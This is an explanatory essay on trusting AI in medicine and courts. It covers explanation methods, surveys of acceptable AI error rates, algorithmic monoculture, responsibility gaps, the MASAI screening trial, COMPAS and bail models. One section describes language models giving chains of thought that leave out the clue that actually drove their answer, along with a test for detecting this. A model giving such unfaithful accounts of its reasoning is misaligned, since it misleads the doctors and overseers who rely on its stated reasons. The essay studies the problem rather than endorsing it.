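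| Group | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

Hatherley and colleagues quote the researchers' statement that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This was true of the factory workers but not of the radiologists. With heat maps, radiologists accepted more of the AI's outputs, both right and wrong, and became more accurate because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. Their acceptance of its wrong outputs rose from 42.3% to 49.2%. With only five wrong outputs, that rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the heat maps helped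 radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

The difference may be due to how easily each group could check the heat map. The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless board, so they could see whether a part was missing at the marked spot. A radiologist still has to decide whether a faint shadow in the marked area is a lesion.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) reports less favourable results from tests of several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and sometimes increased it. But people also finished faster and often made more accurate decisions. These results are compatible with those for the radiologists, since people can make fewer mistakes overall without getting better at noticing the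 machine's mistakes.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jesus and colleagues, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), as evidence that people sometimes do worse with explanations than without them. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed cases using a model and explanations from LIME, a version of SHAP or a third method. With so few analysts, one person's habits could have strongly affected the results.

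*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that whether an explanation helps depends on how much useful information it adds to what people already have. It reanalyses two experiments in which people classified texts with the help of an AI. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the second, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little useful information and were not effective. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

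Explanations therefore seem most useful when they give people information they lack and can quickly check. If checking an explanation takes as long as rereading the scan, a busy doctor may just accept the output.

It is less clear how faithful the explanations have to be. Senoner and colleagues did not compare more and less faithful heat maps, and some of the benefit to radiologists could have come from reassurance. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study (Eiband et al., 2019) in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. A third group of radiologists with meaningless heat maps would have shown how much of the gain came from the maps' content.

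### How much fidelity each use needs

A developer looking for faults in a model can tolerate many wrong explanations. Suppose LIME correctly names the most important feature in 70% of cases, and a classifier relies on the word "Posting" in 50 of 100 cases. The word will still rank first in about 35 explanations, and the developer can confirm that the classifier relies on it by deleting it and running the classifier again. Sullivan agrees that explanations that are only probably right may be good enough for finding errors and bias.

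It is riskier to conclude from sensible-looking explanations that a model has no faults. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge two studies that support this concern. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that explanation methods could produce reassuring results even for untrained models. Adebayo and other colleagues (2022) found that explanations may not show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

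A doctor who has to accept or reject a single output needs an explanation that looks different when the output is wrong. A heat map that highlights a pen mark instead of the lung would be a useful warning, even if it did not show how the network used those pixels. But even a perfectly faithful heat map would be little help if it highlighted the same plausible area for right and wrong outputs. A hospital can test whether explanations help by giving doctors a mix of right and wrong outputs with their explanations and measuring how many of each they accept.

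A defendant who asks why a score is high needs the reason the model actually used. In Sullivan's view, people may not want the most probable reason for a decision when they could have the actual one. If LIME is right in 70% of cases, a developer can look for a pattern across 100 explanations, but the defendant gets only one, which has a 30% chance of being wrong.

A counterfactual explanation avoids part of this problem. It describes a small change to the facts that would have changed the output, for example that one fewer missed court date would have made the score medium instead of high. Software finds the change by running the black box itself on altered facts, so the statement is true of the model. But Sullivan points out that there are usually many such changes, so the software has to choose among them, and different choices can contradict one another. A defendant who hears only about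 the missed court date might not learn that being five years older would have had the same effect.

One explanation is unlikely to suit all these people. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, warns that faithful explanations can be unusable and that the ones people find helpful may have little to do with what the model did. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that developers who try too hard to satisfy users may produce explanations that persuade them instead of informing them.

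### Explanations that language models give of their own answers

When a doctor asks a language model for a diagnosis and the reasons for it, the same model writes both, so there is no separate explanation model whose outputs could differ from the original's. A high fidelity score would mean very little, because the reasons will nearly always support the diagnosis.

The stated reasons may still not be the ones that produced the answer. Páez says that written explanations in general can seem plausible without being true. Barez and colleagues made a similar claim about language models in the title of a 2025 paper, *Chain-of-thought is not explainability*, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

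Researchers can look for omissions in a model's explanations by adding clues to the questions. They might ask 200 clinical questions, then ask them again with an extra line such as "the consultant suspects a blood clot in the lung". If the answer changes to match the clue, the clue made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If this happens on 40 questions and the explanation mentions the clue on only ten, the omission rate is 75%, even if all 40 explanations make medical sense. The test gives no information about the other 160 explanations, because the clue did not change those answers.

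An explanation that leaves out the consultant's suspicion would also fail the prediction test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A reader would wrongly expect the model to give the same diagnosis without the extra line.

The argument from human experts partly supports this view. If the model mentions a swollen calf and low oxygen, and both are in the patient's record, they are evidence of a clot no matter what produced the answer. The doctor would still have to check the record for evidence against a clot, because the model may have left it out. The doctor might also mistake the answer for an independent second opinion when the model has only repeated the consultant's. If the consultant is wrong, the model may give an equally convincing case for the wrong diagnosis.

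### Relying on tested accuracy without an explanation

A rival view is that doctors can do without explanations if a model has proved reliable in tests. Sullivan names London (2019) and Durán and Jongsma (2021) among its supporters. Babic and colleagues took a similar view when they compared medical AI to prescription drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked.

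The experiment with radiologists gives this view some support. Senoner and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how accurate the AI was, and those who saw only its score rejected more than a quarter of its correct outputs. If the radiologists had known that the AI was correct on about 90% of such X-rays, they might have accepted more of those outputs without any heat map. The experiment did not test this, so nobody knows how much of the 4.7-point gain would have come from telling them the AI's accuracy alone.

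Páez objects that a model's past accuracy is not enough to justify trust, because the patterns it learned may not hold in new data. He adds that if an unexpected output harms someone, past accuracy does not help decide who is to blame. An accuracy figure is also the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to identify which one of ten outputs is likely to be wrong. An explanation might help the doctor do that, although the radiologists' results are not encouraging.

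Hatherley and colleagues would give doctors both kinds of information. They cite Theunissen and Browning's (2022) proposal for "institutional explanations", which describe how a company designed its system, tried to avoid bias and worked with future users. They would add figures on reliability and a list of the system's known weaknesses.

A good accuracy rate would help a doctor more than a defendant. Zerilli (2022) writes that most research on explainable AI aims to help interested parties assess whether an automated decision is justified. A good accuracy rate may show that a court was reasonable to use a risk score, but it doesn't let the defendant find out whether their own score relied on a mistake.

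## The view that a machine should make almost no errors

A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient even if the doctor has a perfect explanation of how the model reached it. Many people want a machine to make almost no such errors, even when they know how often doctors and nurses are wrong. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) measured this demand in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. In 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adult members of the public in Sweden. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Respondents saw how well people now do each task, then gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer needlessly.

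The results for chest pain were as follows.

| | Emergencies referred, out of 100 | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals, out of 100 patients who need none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84 | 16 | 66 |
| Physicians' standard for an AI | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Public's standard for an AI | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded better than human performance in the other two tasks. Only 45% of the physicians (about 225 people) and 31% of the public (about 155) replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The public's figure of 100 is probably the median, because a mean of 100 would require every respondent to accept no misses. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, a press release on the survey, says only that many respondents would accept none.

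People wanted almost no errors of one kind only. They would let the AI refer half of the patients who did not need it.

Hospital staff can be stricter with a machine even when little is at stake. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe the first day a Copenhagen hospital used an AI to look for knee osteoarthritis on X-rays. The AI misclassified the first patient. The team then informally polled colleagues, including secretaries, through a phone app at a morning meeting. On average, the 44 people whose answers were counted would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from an AI.

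The researchers had excluded one more person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from an AI. Including that person raises the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for an AI, and narrows the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. In earlier tests against experts, human readers had made errors in 10–14% of such cases and the AI in 13%. The AI therefore did about as well as people, but its error rate was far higher than the staff would accept from a machine on average.

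*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Australian dermatologists and trainees (122 replies, a 16.2% response rate). For an AI that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 30% said it must match the best-performing dermatologist and another 22% said it must do better, a standard almost every dermatologist would fail. Respondents were more lenient about an AI that helps non-specialist staff screen for melanoma, which 38% wanted to equal or beat the best.

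Radiologists gave similar answers about pancreatic cancer, which they detect on scans in 74–96% of cases. In *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging*, Chu, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that 84% would call a tool useful if it detected 95% of cancers, but only 57% would if it detected 90%. Such answers are not always well thought out. In the same survey, 86% called a tool useful if it raised five false alarms per 100 healthy patients, but only 73% did if it raised none.

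### What it costs to refuse a better tool

Suppose a hospital can buy a tool that catches 90 of every 100 chest-pain emergencies and makes 50 needless referrals per 100, the referral rate both Swedish groups require. The tool misses five more emergencies per 100 than the physicians would accept, and ten more than the public would. If the hospital rejects it for that reason, the nurse will continue to miss 16 emergencies per 100 instead of 10, and to make 66 needless referrals per 100 instead of 50.

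Anyone who would still refuse the tool must think that an emergency missed by a machine is worse than one missed by a nurse. If a machine's miss were 1.6 times as bad, the tool's 10 misses would be as bad as the nurse's 16. The physicians' limit of five makes sense if a machine's miss is about three times as bad. The public's limit of zero makes sense only if one miss by a machine is worse than all 16 by the nurse.

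A strict standard might push developers to improve their tools, which would save more patients later. But a hospital could use the 90% tool until a better one arrives. The hospital would also need a very large test to show that any tool misses almost nobody.

So anyone who demands that a machine make almost no errors needs a reason to treat its errors as worse than a person's. There are four serious candidates.

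### The same error at every site

A model that overlooks a certain kind of heart attack affects every clinic that uses it, while a nurse with the same fault affects only one. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another of those clinics gets the same wrong answer. Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type "algorithmic monoculture".

Suppose, using the survey's figures, that every patient the nurse does not refer sees a second nurse, and that the two nurses' errors are independent. The second nurse would catch 84% of the 16 missed emergencies, leaving fewer than three. If both clinics use the 90% tool instead, they both miss the same 10. A tool that is better than either nurse can therefore be worse than the two together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that hiring decisions can similarly get worse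 overall when all employers screen applicants with the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each employer alone.

However, two nurses would make more needless referrals, about 88 per 100 instead of 66. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, since both would struggle with patients with mild symptoms. If the second nurse missed more than 10 of the 16 patients the first had missed, the shared tool would again be better.

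In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured how often several systems fail the same person. They compared commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 11 datasets. On one dataset of spoken commands, three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

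Improvements did little for people whose cases every system got wrong. When a company improved its system, an average of only 10% of the gains came from cases that the other two systems also got wrong, although these cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs tended to be right or wrong together, the dermatologists more so than the models, so a second human opinion may be less independent than it seems. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

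Hospitals might hope to avoid repeated errors by buying from different companies. With language models this may not help much:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
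- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models by majority vote. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

None of these tests involved diagnosis, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Shared training data may contribute to the overlap, since it made outcomes more alike in the experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022).

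Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about monoculture. In their main example, 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, so ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This argument doesn't carry over well to medicine, because the number of correct diagnoses a hospital can make isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, applicants would have a better chance of getting a job with many algorithms than with one. A diagnostic cut-off usually works like this, since one patient's result does not depend on another's.

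Their better argument, which also applies to hospitals, is that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes come from one algorithm. If a shared tool misses heart attacks in women, for example, investigators can combine records from every site to find the fault, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody could do for the same fault in 1,000 nurses.

Repeated errors therefore remain a concern even after comparing 10 misses with 16, but only where patients would otherwise get a fairly independent second opinion. This is a good reason to keep a person or an unrelated test as the second opinion, but not to require the tool to be nearly perfect. The concern matters little for patients whom only one nurse would have assessed.

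### Nobody to answer for the error

When a nurse sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, the patient's family can demand an explanation, and the employer can discipline the nurse. Some philosophers argue that when a machine makes an error, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). The developer did not choose what the model learned, and the doctor could not see what it had learned.

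Many doctors think they are responsible for an AI's mistakes. In the interviews with cancer specialists in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, several said they would answer to the patient for such a mistake, and one said "it's always on the radiologist". *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes a similar view, except for faults that the doctor could not have foreseen or discovered. If the AI is a black box, that exception could cover many of the important errors.

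According to *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. On this view, doctors choose to use the AI and should consider any opacity before they do. Their own judgements are often opaque to them too, and people still hold them responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* replies that a doctor can help cause a harm without being morally to blame for it, and that many people usually contribute to such a decision, including the committees that review high-risk care. The paper also objects that comparing opaque AI with opaque human judgement takes for granted that the latter is acceptable.

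Even if the responsibility gap is real, a lower error rate doesn't close it. If nobody answers for the tool's 10 missed emergencies, nobody would answer for five either. A government could address the gap more directly by deciding in advance who must investigate and pay. According to *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), some scholars already hold that designers and manufacturers should take responsibility for harm their systems cause. But compensation may not satisfy a family that wants someone to admit fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the gap is several problems rather than one.

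*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes the practical concern that AI systems will become "responsibility shields" that take the blame for people's decisions. A hospital that expects to escape blame has less reason to check its tool, so errors could become more common. That is a reason to refuse a tool until someone has agreed to take responsibility for its errors. A family might reasonably think a missed heart attack is worse if nobody will explain it, but it is hard to believe that it is 16 times worse.

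### Errors that a person would not make

Toups and colleagues looked at photographs of faces whose expressions all three commercial systems had misclassified. They had no difficulty labelling these photographs themselves, and all or most human labellers agreed on some of them.

Errors like these could be dangerous even if there are few of them. A nurse is most likely to miss an emergency when the symptoms are mild, and can tell the patient to call back if the symptoms get worse. Suppose the tool's 10 misses include four patients with severe chest pain whom any nurse would have referred. If those four are much more likely to die than the 16 patients the nurse misses, the tool could cause more deaths despite missing fewer patients. Colleagues might not catch these errors in time, because they are used to checking borderline cases rather than obvious ones.

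A hospital can test this by running the tool on past patients, listing the emergencies that the tool missed and the nurse caught, and checking how serious they were. If the tool's misses are no worse than the nurse's, their strangeness is no reason to reject the tool. If they are worse, the hospital should count expected deaths instead of misses, and might still use the tool if staff always refer anyone with severe pain.

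A harder problem is that a test may have overlooked some rare and bizarre failure. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that fear of unknown errors is one source of mistrust in AI. This fear is reasonable for a new tool, and it is a reason to introduce the tool cautiously at a few sites. It should weaken as the tool builds up a track record.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The patients who bear the risk of the tool's errors also benefit from its use. Before anyone falls ill, every patient has a reason to prefer the 90% tool, because it lowers their chance of being missed from 16% to 10%, assuming it is about as good for each group of patients.

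A court's prediction of rearrest is different because a defendant jailed on a false prediction loses months of freedom that nobody can give back, while the main benefit goes to other people, who may be slightly safer from crime. The defendant can reasonably say that no amount of benefit to others makes this fair, and that a court should have to be almost certain before it jails someone.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher Creel's version of this argument, which concerns hiring. She holds that applicants shut out by every employer's algorithm could reasonably reject the system if a feasible alternative with few drawbacks would exclude fewer people. A jailed defendant has a much stronger complaint than a rejected applicant, but the argument still depends on a better alternative being available.

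Suppose judges needlessly jail 16 of every 1,000 defendants and a model would needlessly jail 10, six of whom the judges would also have jailed. Switching to the model would spare ten people and harm four who would otherwise have gone free. Those four would have a serious complaint, but if the court keeps the judges, the ten people the model would have spared can make the same complaint. Neither group can get back the months they spend in jail.

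The irreversibility of jail is therefore a strong argument against jailing anyone on weak evidence, whether it comes from a judge or a model, but not for setting the model a stricter limit than the judge. The harm from a missed heart attack is often irreversible too, and the nurse misses more heart attacks than the model does.

The state harms people whether judges or a machine decide, because the judges' errors are also the state's. This is a reason to doubt that the state does a greater wrong when it newly harms four people than when it fails to spare ten.

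### How much of the demand is algorithm aversion

The demand that machines make almost no errors may come partly from a general reluctance to rely on them after seeing them make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human after seeing each make mistakes.

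The Copenhagen team's reaction looks much like this. Its members had tested the AI beforehand and were surprised at how sceptical one wrong result made them. The AI had an error rate of 13%, so a wrong result for the first patient was weak evidence of a fault. Lenskjold and colleagues think a human error would probably not have caused the same commotion, because people forgive colleagues they know and like.

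It can be reasonable to forgive a colleague's mistake more easily than a machine's, because a new colleague may learn from it. Lenskjold and colleagues note that medical AI approved by the FDA is usually "locked", so it gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. But this difference justifies a stricter standard for the machine only if people do improve and the developer doesn't update the software. If the human error rate used for comparison already includes a year of learning, no further allowance for learning is needed.

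Later research found that aversion to algorithms is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In the Swedish survey, by contrast, physicians were more lenient than the public. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, so some of the resistance may come from a lack of control.

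People's behaviour can also differ from the standard they state. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* cites surveys in which 25% of UK general practitioners used generative AI that was not made for medical use, and 17% of the US public asked such tools about health at least monthly. These surveys covered different people from the Swedish questionnaire, and some may have used the tools for problems less serious than chest pain, such as a sore throat. Still, many people seem willing to use tools that nobody has shown to meet the standard of either Swedish group.

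The Danish poll is the clearest sign of aversion. Misreading a knee X-ray is not life-threatening, and at this hospital a trained person later read every image, so someone could correct the mistake and take responsibility for it. The staff still wanted the AI's error rate to be 40% lower than a human's. Fear of repeated or strange errors might explain part of that gap. The Swedish demand is harder to interpret because a missed heart attack can kill, but respondents knew that the nurse missed 16.

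A survey could test whether people demand near-perfect accuracy out of aversion to machines or for better reasons, namely concern about repeated errors, responsibility and strange failures. It would give everyone the same error rates but vary the details. Some respondents might read that one hospital uses the tool, and others that every hospital does. Other versions could say that the manufacturer must pay for every missed emergency, or that the tool misses the same kinds of patient as the nurse. If people still insisted on 100 out of 100 in every version, those concerns would explain little of their answer.

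## The view that a model need only do better than current practice

The nurse in the Swedish survey misses 16 of every 100 chest-pain emergencies, and will keep missing them if the hospital rejects every tool that misses a few. This is the main argument for a comparative standard, under which a hospital or court should use a model if it makes fewer or less harmful errors than the practice it would replace.

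A model meets this standard if it does better than current practice, which is called its comparator. It doesn't have to be good in absolute terms, so a model that is wrong four times in ten would pass if people are wrong five times in ten. Some versions also accept a model that is slightly worse than people if it saves them enough time.

Regulators have begun to explore similar ideas. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considered assessing generative AI medical devices much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

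### Breast screening with and without AI

A large Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the comparative standard. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial, an AI decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists find cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

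The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance to count the AI as "non-inferior", or no worse than usual practice, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the final results. The table adds the size of each group from The ASCO Post, a cancer news service, and the detection rates from a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

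| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI passed the test because 18% is below the 20% limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

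Two radiologists miss about one cancer in four, and few people would close the screening programme for that reason. A system that misses one in five does better on this measure, but someone who wants a machine to make almost no errors would reject it.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret because finding harmless cancers also raises it. The rates in the table imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers was only about 11 lower. Some of the other 64 or so were probably cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, so the AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they did not need. The trial covered only one screening round, and Sánchez points out that it did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity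 improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

### Whether AI already outperforms doctors

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an article in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, considers AI working without a doctor. In it, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and the investors and entrepreneurs Vinod and Neal Khosla argued that AI already matches or beats doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

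Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence that supporters of this view cite. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those under a doctor's usual care took more than 56.

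Emanuel and Baker-Butler also stress how often doctors are wrong. In a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, they say that US doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15–35% of older people living at home get prescriptions for drugs that geriatricians list as inappropriate for them. Sánchez also gives the estimate of 12 million, which is based on an error rate of about 5% of outpatients.

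*JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, The Medical Republic's reply to the article, attacked the authors' considerable financial interests. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs a company that sells AI-based care. These interests are a reason to check which studies the authors selected, but they don't make the studies wrong.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that diagnosis alone is not the practice of medicine. Wachter likewise thinks the article neglects much of what doctors do for patients, though he agrees that AI will often do better at diagnosis and treatment when someone gives it well-chosen facts. If Wachter is right, hospitals should compare all of a doctor's work with all of what would replace it, because a patient who gets a better diagnosis but no help in coming to terms with it is not necessarily better off.

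Whyte also objected, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, that many of the studies used simulations and did not hide from the assessors which answers came from the AI. The JAMA authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations. Real patients may leave out the symptom that matters. In an Oxford experiment that Wachter cites, AI made much worse diagnoses when lay people described the case to it than when it read a prepared summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that these people were describing somebody else's illness. One participant described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which the patient would have been unlikely to do.

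They can give a better answer by citing Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. The doctors could see the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse.

But a better recommendation does not always make a patient healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so it does not refute a claim about AI working alone. It does show why Zeltzer's study, which compared recommendations and not patient outcomes, can't establish whether AI makes patients healthier. The insulin trial comes closer to establishing this, but it concerns one narrow task.

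### COMPAS against untrained people

Comparisons in criminal justice mostly rely on old court records. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They recruited 400 people through a website for paid online tasks. Each read 50 short descriptions of a defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal history, and guessed whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years.

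| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One untrained person, on average | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 untrained people | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Formula using only age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

On these figures, COMPAS has no clear advantage over a group of people recruited online. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. However, Dressel and Farid had told participants after each guess whether it was right, and judges don't get such immediate feedback. When Lin and colleagues withheld it, people did much worse than the algorithms. The algorithms also did better than people when both had more facts about each defendant.

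In their most striking comparison, people without feedback correctly predicted whether defendants would be arrested for a violent crime about 60% of the time, while COMPAS did so nearly 90% of the time. But only about 11% of the defendants in the Broward County data were arrested for a violent crime, so a rule that predicted no violence from anybody would have been right about 89% of the time. The result is good evidence that people overestimate the risk of violence when it is rare, but much weaker evidence that COMPAS can identify which defendants will be violent. Overestimating that risk still matters in court because it could lead a judge to jail people needlessly.

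### Missing outcomes for people in jail

Neither experiment involved judges, who see the defendant in person. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares a model with judges' bail decisions in New York City. By law, judges there are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will come back to court, so the researchers trained the model to predict missed court dates.

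Researchers who study bail decisions face the selective labels problem. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have returned to court, so nobody can say directly whether the judge was right.

This can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge jails 40 of them after noticing something in the courtroom not recorded there, and releases the other 60, of whom nine (15%) miss court. If 20 of the 40 in jail would also have missed court, the true risk for the whole group is 29%. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate the risk at 15% for everyone, which makes the 40 jailings look like mistakes.

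Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although cases reach them more or less at random. The method works as follows:

1. Take the defendants whom lenient judges released, since the court knows what all of them did. Say the judges released 900 of 1,000, and 135 missed court.
2. Let the model choose which of these 900 to jail until it has jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. If the stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, the model jails another 100.
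3. Compare the results. If 50 of the model's 100 missed court, 85 missed dates remain. If 108 of the stricter judge's 800 missed court, the model did better.

The method requires no guesses about defendants whose outcomes are unknown. But it can't assess the effect of releasing people whom even lenient judges jail. To estimate that, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records.

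In their simulation, using the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. The second figure depends more on the assumption about jailed defendants. Without relying on that assumption, they also found that judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and that more than half of those released then missed court.

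Newer studies of tools that courts use are less encouraging. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine facts such as age and earlier missed court dates. They found that seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following its recommendations every time would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges elsewhere who overruled an algorithm. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better.

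These results are compatible, because the New York model was much more complex than a nine-item points system and the courts were different. But a court can't use the New York simulation to justify buying a different tool, and has to compare that tool with its own judges.

### Cars that are slightly safer than drivers

Kalra and Groves (2017) made the best-known case for the comparative standard in *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They compared putting self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied how fast people adopted the cars and how fast the cars improved. Selling the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved more than half a million extra lives over several decades.

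Little of this benefit comes from the first cars. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 370 lives a year. They would save many more once they were common and much safer, so the argument depends on early sales speeding up that improvement.

A bad crash could do the opposite. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's owner, General Motors, stopped developing robotaxis the following year. The reaction had as much to do with how openly Cruise described the crash to regulators as with the crash itself, but a company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers will have many crashes to explain.

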